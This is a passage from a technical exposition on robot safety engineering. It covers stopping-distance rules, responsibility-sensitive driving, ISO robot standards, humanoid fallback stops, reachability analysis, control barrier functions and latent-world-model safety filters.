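$$\gamma\,|r| > \frac{s^2}{2b}+\left(\frac{A}{b}+1\right)\left(\frac{A}{2}\varepsilon^2+\varepsilon s\right).$$

The right-hand side is the static distance. With a 60-degree field of view, the minimum permitted turning radius at this speed is 0.90 metres for the old robot and 0.39 metres for the new one. The condition doesn't account for the camera's range. On a nearly straight path, $r$ is so large that the inequality always holds, so a robot with a 3-metre camera still needs the separate speed cap.

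### Whether visibility belongs in the rule

Passive orientation safety looks like a counterexample to the claim that a rule can leave out the robot's sensors. Passive safety may force a moving robot to stop when somebody is close behind it, even if driving away would increase the gap. A robot with no rear camera has a bigger problem because it can never rule out that somebody is there. Passive orientation safety makes an exception so that this robot can keep moving.

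But the exception could equally well go among the assumptions. Let $R$ be passive safety and let $Q$ stand for the excused situation, in which the obstacle came from out of sight and the robot kept within its field of view. The two statements

$$A \land S \Rightarrow (R \lor Q) \qquad\text{and}\qquad (A \land \neg Q) \land S \Rightarrow R$$

are logically equivalent. (In these two formulas $A$ again stands for the assumptions.) The engineer has to prove the same thing either way, and the robot drives in the same way. The difference comes after a collision with somebody who stepped out from the side. If $Q$ is in the rule, the robot complied. If $\neg Q$ is an assumption, the robot broke the rule because the assumption was false.

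The choice is therefore mainly about blame, as the researchers acknowledge. Mitsch and colleagues consider an obstacle at fault if it comes from outside the observable region and hits the robot. Mitsch, Quesel and Platzer argue more generally that a requirement such as "never collide" is often unachievable, because others can always force a collision, and that researchers doing formal work then have to ask whose action caused it. They give each agent a *domain of responsibility* and blame an agent if it hits something that was in its domain when it began its manoeuvre. They mention the range of a laser scanner as one possible domain.

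Blame of this kind depends on what happened before the crash. A crash caused by a car cutting in can look identical at the moment of impact to one caused by the driver behind falling asleep, but the car in front is to blame for the first and the car behind for the second. The orientation formula therefore has to record what was visible when the robot chose its curve. The scheme also has gaps, because two agents that can make sudden fast turns may collide although neither was in the other's domain, and then neither is guilty.

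For a delivery robot, tying the area it is responsible for to its sensor seems a mistake. Mitsch and colleagues recommend passive orientation safety for structured spaces such as roads with lanes, where others can easily work out where a robot is going and what it can observe. But someone coming out of an office can't tell how wide the robot's camera view is. It would be fairer to define the area publicly, for instance as the half-circle ahead of the robot. The paper notes that nobody collides if every robot and obstacle takes responsibility for its own 180 degrees. Such a rule refers to directions in the corridor, so a manufacturer who fits a 60-degree camera must add cameras or find some other way to comply.

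In the model, $\mathit{Visible}$ takes an arbitrary value instead of depending on where the person is standing, and the paper suggests that an implementation can rely on sensors reporting only the obstacles they detect. On that reading, a person in a wheelchair directly ahead counts as invisible if the detector fails to recognise them. The robot could then hit them without breaking the rule, much as a robot with a dead camera complied with Baley's version of the First Law. An engineer can avoid this by defining "visible" geometrically, as inside the field of view with nothing in between, and treating the detector's reliability as an assumption.

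### The same calculation for cars

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), a set of driving rules developed at the company Mobileye. No car can guarantee that it will avoid every accident. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with others on all sides, could not protect itself if they all closed in, and it could avoid such situations only by staying off the road. The rules are therefore designed so that a car never *causes* an accident, by a standard based on the legal duty to exercise reasonable care.

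For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{u^2}{2\,b_{\min}}+\frac{\rho\,(u+v_r)}{2}-\frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_{\max}}\right\},$$

where $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars and $\rho$ is the response time. In the worst case the rear car accelerates at its greatest rate, $a_{\max}$, for the whole response time and reaches the speed $u = v_r + \rho\,a_{\max}$. It must then brake at a rate of at least $b_{\min}$, while the front car brakes at $b_{\max}$, the hardest braking that the rule expects of it. Apart from the last term, this is the distance that the corridor robot needs for a stationary obstacle. The last term is negative because the car in front also needs some distance to stop.

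Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, gives sample values of 0.3 seconds for the response time, 2 metres per second squared for acceleration, and 4 and 8 metres per second squared for the two braking rates. If both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour), the safe distance is about 34 metres. If the car in front could stop instantly, it would be about 59 metres.

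Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that the rear car cannot know how well the front car brakes. A very high value for $b_{\max}$ covers more cases but stops traffic from flowing. They propose that regulators set these parameters, perhaps with different values for robotic and human drivers or for ice and dry road. While $b$ in the corridor formula describes the robot's brakes, $b_{\min}$ in RSS is a duty to brake at least that hard, and a car whose brakes cannot manage it cannot follow the rule. Likewise, $b_{\max}$ is the hardest braking that other drivers may reasonably expect of the car in front, even if that car can physically brake harder.

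Hasuo describes the result as a kind of contract in which each car may assume that the others follow the principles of responsible driving, but must also follow them itself. After an accident, whoever did not follow them is liable. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof in KeYmaera X that cars following the same-lane rule do not collide. Unlike the absence of collisions, responsibility is not a physical property, and Hasuo notes that the matching argument about it is informal because the principles themselves are informal. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) separates the two further by treating RSS as obligations and permissions, such as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving, and formalising them without using the equations of the cars' motion.

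RSS is stricter than passive orientation safety about what a car cannot see. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that a driver who says "but I couldn't see him" after an accident should often have been more careful, since a child may be standing behind a parked car. But they do not want the car to assume the worst about every hidden spot, because that would make it far too timid. Somebody has to decide what it is reasonable to expect from a hidden child, and that decision depends on facts about children and streets.

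The assumption about people also makes a large difference in the corridor. For somebody standing on a residential street, RSS allows half a second of delay, with acceleration and braking of 2 metres per second squared, so they can move 0.5 metres before stopping. Adding this to the old robot's own stopping distance gives 1.44 metres, less than half of the 3.04 metres the same robot needs if the person may set off at 1.5 metres per second and never stop.

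### The same calculation for factory arms

ISO/TS 15066, the factory specification that also limits contact forces, has a *protective separation distance*. This is the shortest permissible distance between a person and any hazardous moving part of the robot. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) gives the formula as

$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.$$

$S_h$ is how far the person walks while the robot reacts and stops, assuming a speed of 1.6 metres per second unless their actual speed is measured. $S_r$ is how far the robot moves while reacting, and $S_s$ is how far it moves while stopping. The intrusion distance $C$ is how far a part of the body can get past the sensor before the sensor responds. $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ are the uncertainties in the positions of the person and the robot.

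Without the last three terms, this is passive safety for a robot that does not accelerate. For the old delivery robot and a person walking at 1.5 metres per second, the first three terms are 1.8, 0.2 and 0.5 metres, which add up to 2.50 metres, as before.

The safe distance varies a good deal between robots. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates 0.236 metres for the UR10e arm, assuming that it stops in a tenth of a second and leaving out the uncertainty about the person and the intrusion distance. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) calculates about 0.8 metres for the UR3 arm, which takes 0.4 seconds to stop. That total includes the 0.64 metres the person walks while the arm is stopping.

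All three calculations combine facts about sensors, actuators and people:

| Calculation | Sensing | Actuation | Behaviour of others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive safety | errors in position and speed; part of $\varepsilon$ | $A$, $b$, loss of braking; part of $\varepsilon$ | $V$ |
| RSS, same lane | part of $\rho$ | $a_{\max}$, $b_{\min}$; part of $\rho$ | $b_{\max}$ |
| ISO/TS 15066 | $C$, $Z_d$, $Z_r$; part of the reaction time | stopping time and distance; part of the reaction time | walking speed |

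The table sorts individual quantities rather than whole terms, because several terms combine quantities from different columns. It leaves out the current speeds. The term $V\,s/b$ multiplies the person's speed by the robot's braking time, and $S_h$, which stands for the person's movement, combines the same quantities. Reaction time also has more than one part. *A Multisensory Edge-Cloud Platform for Opportunistic Radio Sensing in Cobot Environments* (2021) separates the time to detect the worker, including any remote processing, from the time to trigger the stop. An engineer needs that split to decide whether to buy a faster detector or better brakes.

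Better sensing can shorten the safe distance considerably. A light curtain stops the robot as soon as anyone crosses it, but the methods described in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) continuously measure a person's pose and calculate everywhere the person and the robot could reach. These methods let the robot keep working with someone only about 0.2 metres away.

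### One proof for many robots

Mitsch and colleagues leave $A$, $b$, $\varepsilon$ and $V$ as symbols, and their theorems hold for every permitted value. A manufacturer who fits a better sensor can put a smaller $\varepsilon$ into the formula without redoing the proof. This is strong evidence that a formal safety rule need not be rewritten for each robot. The rule for passive safety contains none of the robot's parameters, and a single formula calculates the safe distance from them.

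The rule still depends on the robot, because someone has to supply the values. If the manufacturer overstates how hard the robot can brake, the theorem does not apply to that robot. Mitsch and colleagues also generate checks that compare a running robot with the model. An engineer can replace a hard limit with a statistical bound, such as a walking speed that people rarely exceed, but then the guarantee holds only with a certain probability.

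The symbols also cover only the differences between robots that the model includes. The theorems are about wheeled robots that drive forwards in arcs and can always brake, whereas a humanoid robot may fall over if it stops abruptly. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) discusses where to put a light curtain in front of a humanoid. It uses a simpler standard formula, in which the distance is the person's speed multiplied by the total stopping time, plus an allowance for the curtain. That allowance depends on the smallest object the curtain can detect, and is 128 millimetres for a 30-millimetre object. But the humanoid's stopping time depends on how it balances and where it is in its stride, and it may be walking towards the curtain. The paper therefore presents its distance as a bound based on the longest stopping time measured, not as a certified value.

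A detector that sometimes misses people causes a similar difficulty. The theorem on position error covers a robot that is wrong about its own location by a bounded amount. An engineer can allow for errors in a person's position by treating the person as larger, but this does not help if the detector misses the person entirely.

A proof that holds for all values also doesn't guarantee that every robot can do its job. Suppose a robot accelerates and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, reacts within 0.1 seconds and shares a building with people who move at up to 2 metres per second. Even from a standstill, it needs 0.42 metres of clearance to start moving. In a doorway with only 0.25 metres to spare, it satisfies passive safety but can never start.

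Mitsch and colleagues therefore prove some liveness properties as well, and these bring the robot's abilities back in. Their robot can cross an intersection if the other vehicle never drops below some minimum speed and so cannot block the way for ever. It can stop inside a target area of length $L$ if its approach speed $v$ satisfies

$$v\varepsilon+\frac{v^2}{2b} < L.$$

If the parcel bay is 20 centimetres long and the robots approach it at half a metre per second, the new robot needs 11 centimetres to stop, so it is guaranteed to stop in the bay. The old one needs 22.5 centimetres, so it has to approach more slowly.

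## Choosing what the robot does when it must not go on

The braking proofs assume that a robot can always brake and that it does no harm once it has stopped. Both assumptions suit the delivery robot. If one of its sensors fails, the controller can cut the power, which makes spring-loaded brakes close on the wheels, and the robot becomes a stationary obstacle in the corridor. A robot's *fallback action* is what it does when its intended action would break the rule. Stopping is usually a good fallback action for a machine that stands on four wheels.

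A drone that cuts its power 10 metres up in a stairwell hits whatever is below at about 14 metres per second. It can hover instead, but it has to start descending while it still has enough charge to land.

A two-legged robot stays upright only by constantly correcting its balance. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), written for a study group of the engineers' association IEEE, draws on data about more than 160 humanoid models, which on average are 163 centimetres tall and weigh 66 kilograms. If such a robot loses power, it is likely to fall and trap anyone underneath.

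| Body | Without power | Fallback action | What the fallback still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four wheels, spring-loaded brakes | It halts | Cut the power | Distance to stop |
| Drone | It falls | Hover, then land | Rotors, charge, clear ground |
| Two legs | It topples or slumps | Step to a standstill, or sink to the floor | Joints, sense of balance, room to step |

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes an early version of the company's two-legged robot Digit that had its safety controller outside the body. When communication with the controller failed, Digit fell, which created risks that nobody had planned for. Agility then put a safety computer on board and added a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered while the robot slows down and cuts the power only afterwards.

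Other companies have chosen differently, according to Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* (2026). Neura Robotics says its 80-kilogram humanoid first tries to recover its balance and, if that fails, collapses onto itself like a demolished building. Dexmate replaced legs with a heavy wheeled base that holds the battery.

Prather and Keller note that most safety standards contain the phrase "No new hazards shall be introduced during a stop". A humanoid in mid-stride may have to take another step or swing an arm to come to rest, and either could hit somebody. The phrase applies to any robot body, but the assumption that a machine without power is harmless fails for a humanoid. "Never strike a person" also needs no change, because a robot that topples onto someone has struck them. But "when someone presses the red button, cut the power" is a controller specification,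 and it was right only for the kinds of robot it was written for.

### ISO 25785-1

No ISO standard yet covers industrial robots that have to balance actively. According to the proposal for one, which the British standards body BSI published, the standard for driverless trucks excludes such robots, ISO 10218 does not deal with the risks of a robot that moves around, and the standard for service robots does not apply in industry.

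ISO approved work on the new standard, ISO 25785-1, in May 2025. In June 2026 ISO listed it at stage 30.20, meaning the committee had begun consultation on a draft, so the requirements can still change. Carole Franklin of the American trade association A3 told ZDNet Korea (2026), in *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다*, that the committee aims to publish in about May 2028. DIN, the German standards body, has opened a project for a German and European edition.

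The draft applies to any robot that needs active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, including four-legged robots and machines that balance on wheels. Franklin says the industry found it hard to agree on what a humanoid is, so the committee grouped robots by whether they can fall over when they lose power. The draft excludes airborne robots and covers only workplaces that restrict or exclude the public, so it would not apply to a humanoid that carries parcels through a shopping centre.

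A separate ISO working draft covers other industrial mobile robots and excludes those that balance actively, so ISO has divided its requirements by body type. This is a sensible way to organise specifications and assumptions, but a worker needs the same protection from both kinds of robot.

The committee also has to decide how to measure whether a balancing robot is safe enough. Existing standards usually limit dangerous failures per hour. That suits a relay that cuts the power to a motor, because the relay either works or has failed. A humanoid can fall with every part in working order, for example if somebody bumps it on a slippery floor. Prather and Keller argue that success rates in realistic tests are a better measure of this risk. When they wrote in September 2025, there was no standard procedure for testing how well a robot keeps its balance.

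### The safe set of a cart

A fallback works only if the robot starts it in time. The *safe set*, which mathematicians call the viability kernel, contains every state from which the robot has some way of keeping the rule for ever. If $F$ is the set of forbidden states, then

$$\text{safe set} = \{x : \text{some course of action starting at } x \text{ never enters } F\}.$$

A state has to include everything that affects what happens next. For a drone this means the battery charge as well as the position and speed, because a drone that hovers safely now may not have enough charge left to land.

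The simplest example is a cart that must not run into a wall. It is $d$ metres from the wall, moves towards it at speed $v$, and can brake at up to $b$ metres per second squared. Its braking distance, $v^2/2b$, must be no more than $d$, so the highest safe speed is

$$v = \sqrt{2bd}.$$

| Distance to wall (m) | Highest safe speed, $b = 1$ (m/s) | Highest safe speed, $b = 0.5$ (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
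| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 2.00 |

Halving the braking lowers the highest safe speed by 29% at every distance. A cart 2 metres from the wall and moving towards it at 1.8 metres per second can stop with 0.38 metres to spare using the stronger brakes, but with the weaker ones it will hit the wall at 1.1 metres per second, whatever the controller does. With the weaker brakes, the cart has therefore already left the safe set, although it hasn't yet broken the rule because it hasn't touched anything.

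### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Few robots have a safe set that fits into one line of algebra. *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* is a general method of calculating it. The engineer starts with a margin function $\ell(s)$, which is negative when state $s$ is forbidden. For the cart, $\ell$ can be the distance to the wall, with positions beyond the wall counted as negative. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, give the equation for a robot that acts in discrete steps:

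$$V(s) = \min\Bigl\{\ell(s),\; \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} V\bigl(f(s,a)\bigr)\Bigr\}.$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions the robot can take, and $f(s,a)$ is the state it reaches by taking action $a$ in state $s$. The value $V(s)$ is the smallest margin the robot will have from $s$ onward if it acts as well as possible. The safe set consists of the states where $V$ is zero or more.

A computer can find $V$ by setting it equal to $\ell$ everywhere and applying the equation repeatedly until nothing changes. Suppose a toy cart is 2 squares from the wall at speed 3. Each turn it can reduce its speed by 1, and then it moves as many squares as its new speed. The margin is 2, so the value starts at 2. The first application covers the next turn, when the cart slows to 2 and reaches the wall, so the value drops to 0. The second covers the turn after that, when the cart slows to 1 and goes one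 square into the wall, so the value drops to −1 and stays there. This is the striking-out procedure for the guard door with numbers in place of "allowed" and "forbidden".

For the ordinary cart, while it is moving towards the wall, the result is

$$V = d - \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

The margin function contains only the distance to the wall, so it comes directly from the world-level rule. The brakes enter the calculation through $\mathcal{A}$ and $f$. If a person can also move, the engineer takes the minimum over the person's possible moves as well, which makes the calculation a game between the person and the robot.

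### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* $B$ gives a condition that a controller can check at each step. No forbidden state may have a value of zero or more. For every state $s$ where $B(s)$ is zero or more, the robot must also have an action $a$ such that

$$B\bigl(f(s,a)\bigr) \ge \alpha\, B(s), \qquad 0 \le \alpha < 1.$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.9, the value may fall by at most a tenth of its current value in each step. It can shrink towards zero but never become negative, so the robot never reaches a forbidden state. (The original definition requires the inequality in all states, but these states are enough for safety.) The function $V$ from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability satisfies the condition. Nakamura and colleagues point out that the margin $\ell$ generally does not, because a cart can be some distance from the wall and still be unable to stop in time.

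Engineers often write a barrier function by hand, and it is easy to forget the limits of the brakes. Suppose someone decides that the robot must stay at least one second's travel from the wall:

$$B = d - v \times (1\ \text{second}).$$

This works if the robot's braking is unlimited. At 2 metres per second and 2 metres from the wall, $B$ is zero. The distance shrinks at 2 metres per second, so the robot has to brake at 2 metres per second squared to keep $B$ from falling below zero. As it slows it needs less braking, and it approaches the wall without touching it.

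The cheaper delivery robot can brake at only 0.5 metres per second squared. In the same state, it has no action that satisfies the inequality, and it hits the wall at 1.4 metres per second. The function described the forbidden region correctly, but it was not a barrier function for this robot. Replacing it with $d - v^2/2b$ solves the problem, but the engineer has to change the new function whenever the brakes change, because $b$ is the robot's maximum braking deceleration.

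### From switching to correcting

The simplest safety filter based on the safe set is *least restrictive*. It lets a command through if the next state would still be in the safe set, and otherwise carries out the fallback action. With an exact safe set, this filter never intervenes needlessly, but the cart drives normally until the last possible moment and then brakes with full force, which could spill a load such as soup.

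A filter can instead make the smallest correction that satisfies the barrier condition. If $a_{\mathrm{task}}$ is the command the controller proposed, the filter chooses

$$a^* = \arg\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \lVert a - a_{\mathrm{task}}\rVert \quad \text{such that} \quad B\bigl(f(s,a)\bigr) \ge \alpha\, B(s).$$

Suppose a cart with $b = 1$ is 0.8 metres from the wall and moving towards it at 1 metre per second, and its controller outputs a command to accelerate at 0.5 metres per second squared for the next tenth of a second. The current value of $B = d - v^2/2b$ is 0.3.

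| $\alpha$ | Lowest value allowed after the step | Acceleration the filter sends (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50, as requested |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 0.9 | 0.27 | −0.69 |

With $\alpha$ at 0, the filter leaves the command unchanged. At 0.5 it reduces the command slightly, and at 0.9 it is already braking. A higher $\alpha$ makes the filter intervene earlier and more gently. All three settings keep the cart from hitting the wall, so the choice depends on comfort and the task.

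Nakamura and colleagues compared the two kinds of filter, both learned from camera images, on a robot arm that had to lift an open bag without spilling its contents. The switching filter could prevent a spill but also keep the arm from lifting the bag. With smooth correction, the share of attempts that succeeded safely rose from 38% to 80%.

### Safe sets for bodies with many joints

The calculation grows exponentially with the number of quantities in the state. The cart's state has two, so a grid with 100 values for each has 10,000 points. The Unitree G1, a humanoid often used in research, has 29 joints. Recording each joint's angle and speed takes 58 numbers, and even ten values for each would give $10^{58}$ points.

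The usual reply is to estimate the safe set by trial in simulation. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, do this for an emergency stop. Their fallback brings the G1 to a stable stand with both feet on the floor and both arms raised. They put a simulated robot into some state, trigger the fallback, and record whether the robot reaches the stand without falling or colliding. A neural network then learns to estimate

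$$V_{\mathrm{stop}}(x) = \Pr(\text{the fallback reaches the stand in time, with no failure on the way} \mid x).$$

During operation, the robot can trigger the fallback itself when the estimate drops below a chosen threshold. Because a competent robot can stop from most of the states it visits, random trials give little information about where stopping becomes impossible. Sun and colleagues therefore run extra simulations where the network is uncertain or wrong.

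The network estimates only part of the safe set, the states from which one particular fallback works. A state counts as unsafe if that fallback fails, even if another sequence of steps would have kept the robot upright. The estimate is also not a proof, because the network can be wrong about a state that nobody simulated.

*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) adds a second fallback. If an upright stop looks unlikely to work, the robot stops trying to stand and goes down with its joints resisting the motion, because a forced stop can end in a worse fall. It attempts to stand still only if the outputs of two networks both support it. One network estimates the probability that the stop will succeed, and the other learns a reachability value from the robot's height, tilt and speed.

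Tests on a simulated G1 started it in 179,650 postures and movements taken from recordings of people, and the stopping controller succeeded in 96.4% of them. It succeeded in more than 94% of cases below 2 metres per second and could recover from speeds of up to around 2 to 3 metres per second.

Long and colleagues give their stopping controller no information about the robot's task, so that one controller can serve every job the robot does. The evidence that this works is mixed. A version trained on states from walking fell in only 1.31% of stops from imitated human movements, while a version trained on imitated movements fell in 7.99% of stops from walking. The controller can apparently work without information about the task, but its training still has to cover the states that the task produces.

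### Caution and its costs

Engineers also object that safety filters are too cautious. A filter that assumes the worst about everyone will slow the robot beside every open door, though hardly anyone steps out. Defenders answer that an exact safe set excludes only states from which no action by the robot could guarantee that it keeps the rule. If the robot is too slow, the assumptions about people may be too pessimistic or the brakes too weak, and the engineer can change either. If the filter uses an estimated probability of stopping successfully, the engineer makes the trade-off explicit by setting a threshold. A lower threshold gives the robot more freedom but accepts more failed stops.

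This answer works better for carts than for humanoids. An overcautious cart arrives late, but a humanoid that is too cautious to attempt an upright stop goes to the floor, possibly onto someone. Long and colleagues report that their two networks wrongly approved 3.89% of the stops that would fail, and that 99.78% of the approved stops succeeded. If both figures come from the same 179,650 starts, the networks must also have rejected about a third of the stops that would have worked, and each rejection would have put a robot on the floor unnecessarily.

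A safe set is also only as accurate as the model it is based on. If the model doesn't account for a wet floor weakening the brakes, the filter will let the robot go too fast, as happened with the cheaper robot's speed cap. Sun and colleagues reduce such errors by starting their simulations from states recorded on the real robot, so that only the stop is simulated, and by randomly varying the simulation's physical properties.

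For the cart, the engineer can calculate the safe set using the weakest braking expected. With $b$ at 0.3 instead of 0.5, the cart can stop on the wet floor, but it will approach every wall 23% more slowly than necessary on dry days unless it can tell that the floor is dry.

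## Checking that the sensors show what the rule is about

A filter can allow for a wet floor only if the robot can detect that the floor is wet. The observability condition from supervisory control tests exactly whether the sensors provide enough information, but it needs a hand-written list of events. Many newer robots have no such list and instead learn a *world model*, a neural network that compresses camera images into a set of numbers, the *latent state*, and predicts how each action will change it. A *latent safety filter* then evaluates actions using the latent state instead of positions and speeds. If the latent state leaves out something the rule is about, the filter cannot check whether an action would break the rule.

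### Wax on a hot plate

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested such filters on a robot arm that held a pan of wax over a hot plate. The wax must never get hotter than 72°C:

$$\Box\,(T_{\mathit{wax}} \le 72).$$

This rule is world-level because it doesn't mention a camera. The arm had a colour camera and an infrared camera, and could only raise or lower the pan. Kim and colleagues recorded 180 lifts under human control and labelled each moment safe or unsafe from the brightness of the wax in the infrared image. They trained one filter on colour images alone and another on colour and infrared images. Both filters learned from the infrared-based labels, and so from a correct statement of the rule.

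In the test, the ordinary controller left the pan on the plate, and the filter had to override it. The filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials with both cameras, but failed to lift it in 85% of trials with colour alone.

Wax often looks partly melted by the time it reaches 72°C, so the colour images contained a clue to its temperature. But the colour-only model was bad at predicting what a lift would do. When Kim and colleagues had each model predict 16 steps ahead, the colour-only model wrongly predicted overheating in 14.9% of cases, against 0.4% for the model with both cameras. It predicted overheating even for one recorded lift that kept the wax safe. If a model predicts overheating whether or not the robot lifts the pan, a safety filter can't use those predictions to choose lifting.

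The same kind of failure occurred in a simulation where a small vehicle starts on a hot plate and must leave before it overheats. The infrared image always shows the vehicle's temperature. In the colour image, the vehicle looks the same however hot it gets on the plate, and burn marks appear only after it has driven off. The filter with infrared accelerated the vehicle off the plate, while the colour-only filter stopped it on the plate and kept it there.

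Staying put was the best action by the filter's measure. The filter searches for actions after which the predicted latent states all count as safe, and the colour-only model could detect overheating only from visible burn marks. Driving off might reveal such marks but staying never would, so the filter rated the vehicle safe while it burned.

In effect, the controller had learned to follow the rule "no image ever shows a burnt vehicle". Baley's amended First Law had a similar defect, but the consequences are worse here because training encouraged the controller to avoid the evidence. Under the temperature rule, this vehicle counts as unsafe, but it would have counted as safe under a rule about camera images. This is a good argument for keeping cameras out of the rule.

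### Danger that shows too late

Kim and colleagues call the wax problem an *estimation gap*, meaning that the robot cannot tell from its observations whether it is breaking the rule now. In a *prediction gap*, the robot can recognise a violation once it has happened but cannot predict it. The delivery robot would have an estimation gap if its wheel could rest on somebody's foot below the camera's view. It would have a prediction gap at a closed office door, because the image does not show whether somebody is about to walk out.

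The experiment on prediction gaps used an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The arm tilted it over a plate, under the rule that no rice may spill. A spill was defined as more than five grains visible in the colour camera's image, so that camera could always recognise a spill afterwards. Before a spill, full and empty bottles looked alike. The gripper's finger also had a touch sensor.

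Kim and colleagues trained world models on 650 recorded motions, half of them with an empty bottle. They also trained a controller to cause spills, then had it tilt a full bottle 50 times. The colour-only model had put the chance of a spill below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one. The model with touch made that mistake once.

For a rule of the form "this never happens", a prediction gap is as serious as an estimation gap, because the robot has already broken the rule by the time the grains are visible on the plate.

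### How much a sensor reveals

An engineer would like to find an estimation gap before the wax burns. Kim and colleagues measure how much an observation $X$ reduces uncertainty about the safety label $Y$, which is either "safe" or "unsafe". Uncertainty here means entropy, written $H$, which is zero when the label is certain and largest when both labels are equally likely. The *mutual information* is the reduction in entropy,

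$$I(Y;X) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X),$$

and dividing it by $H(Y)$ gives a share between 0 and 1. A sensor that always settles whether the robot is safe scores 1, and one that has nothing to do with safety scores 0.

The second term is hard to calculate for images, so Kim and colleagues estimate it. They train a very simple classifier to guess the label from the encoded image and use its errors to calculate a lower bound on the mutual information. They also report the classifier's accuracy (the share of labels it gets right) and its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on safe and unsafe images).

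| Task and sensor | Share of uncertainty removed | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wax, colour | 0.221 | 0.870 | 0.626 |
| Wax, infrared | 0.801 | 0.969 | 0.983 |
| Wax, both | 0.853 | 0.979 | 0.988 |
| Rice, colour | 0.962 | 0.994 | 0.988 |
| Rice, touch | 0.221 | 0.838 | 0.687 |
| Rice, both | 0.968 | 0.995 | 0.988 |

For the wax, the colour camera's plain accuracy is only a little lower than the infrared camera's, at 0.870 against 0.969, because most images are safe. In Kim and colleagues' tests of wax predictions, about a tenth of the samples were unsafe. If the same share holds here, a program that ignores the image and always answers "safe" would score 0.90 and beat the colour camera. The colour camera's two accuracy figures would then imply that the classifier recognised about 93% of the safe images but only 32% of the dangerous ones. A program that always answers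 "safe" has zero mutual information, because its answer never changes.

A low score is only a lower bound on the information in the images, because a better classifier might find more and the encoder may have discarded something the camera recorded.

A high score can also be misleading. Colour scores 0.962 for the rice, although the colour-only model failed to predict most spills. The score covers only the current label, and rice on the plate is easy to see. To test prediction separately, Kim and colleagues give the model three moments of a recording, have it predict the next 16 steps from the robot's actions, and compare the predicted labels with the real ones. The two rice models did almost equally well overall because most of the samples were easy. Where they disagreed, the model with touch was right about three-quarters of the time.

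### Remedies and their price

The obvious remedy for an estimation gap is to fit the missing sensor. Kim and colleagues tried the cheaper option of using the infrared camera only in training. The new model received only colour images, but during training it had to reconstruct both the colour and the infrared images. The robot then worked at the hot plate using colour images alone.

This filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. It could not make the colour images more informative, and its mutual information score was 0.15, no better than before. But it predicted the results of actions better. It had learned that lifting a pan makes overheating less likely than leaving it, which holds at any temperature.

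The filter trained with infrared but run without it still could not detect when to lift the pan. The infrared camera covers 57 to 77°C. If brightness rises evenly over that range, this filter lifted the pan at about 67°C on average, with a standard deviation of 4 degrees, while the filter with both cameras lifted it at about 71°C, with a standard deviation of 1.5 degrees. The difference hardly matters for wax, but a cook who needs the pan at 70°C would often get it back too cold.

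For the rice, Kim and colleagues left the model alone and changed how cautious the controller was. The controller tilts the bottle only if the predicted chance of a spill stays below a threshold, and otherwise holds still. They chose the threshold by *conformal calibration*, which works as follows:

1. Pour from a full bottle 50 times, and note the chance of a spill that the model predicted for each movement that caused one.
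2. Put the 50 values in order and take the sixth lowest as the threshold.
3. If the next spill comes from the same conditions as these 50, it is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order. The chance that its prediction falls below the threshold, so that the controller allows it, is at most 6 in 51, or just under 12%.

The threshold was 0.24 for the model with touch and 0.02 for the colour-only model, which underestimated the risk so much that even a predicted chance of 2% had to count as a warning.

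| Bottle | Colour only: poured | Colour and touch: poured |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 14% | 14% |
| Empty | 18% | 60% |

Both controllers spilled about as often as the calibration allows, but the colour-only controller refused to tilt a harmless empty bottle in 82% of trials. It treated the two bottles almost alike, as the observability theorem suggests it would when they look alike. Because calibration limited its spills, its mistakes were mostly needless refusals.

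The rule was that no rice may spill, so a controller that spills from one full bottle in seven breaks it. An engineer could lower the permitted spill rate, but the colour-only controller would then pour even less from empty bottles. At a permitted rate of zero, it would never pour, just as the factory arm with no lock on its guard door could never start.

### Safe actions that a filter refuses

Missing information is only one cause of excessive caution. In the open-bag experiment by Nakamura and colleagues, a spill was clearly visible on camera, yet the switching filter stalled the arm far more often than smooth correction did.

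A filter can also be too cautious because the encoder discards information the camera recorded. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, propose measuring this with recorded actions labelled safe or unsafe. They group similar latent states and similar actions into cells. A filter that makes one decision per cell can't refuse the unsafe actions in a cell without also refusing the safe ones. The *overlap* is the share of all safe actions that lie in a cell with at least one unsafe action.

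Suppose a recording contains 100 safe actions. Sixty are in a cell with no unsafe actions, 30 share a cell with one unsafe action, and 10 share a cell with 20 unsafe actions. The overlap is 0.40. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse everything in the last two cells to reject all the unsafe actions, so it also refuses 40 of the 100 safe ones. Mootz and colleagues prove that, in general, the overlap equals the smallest share of safe actions that such a filter must refuse in order to reject every recorded unsafe action.

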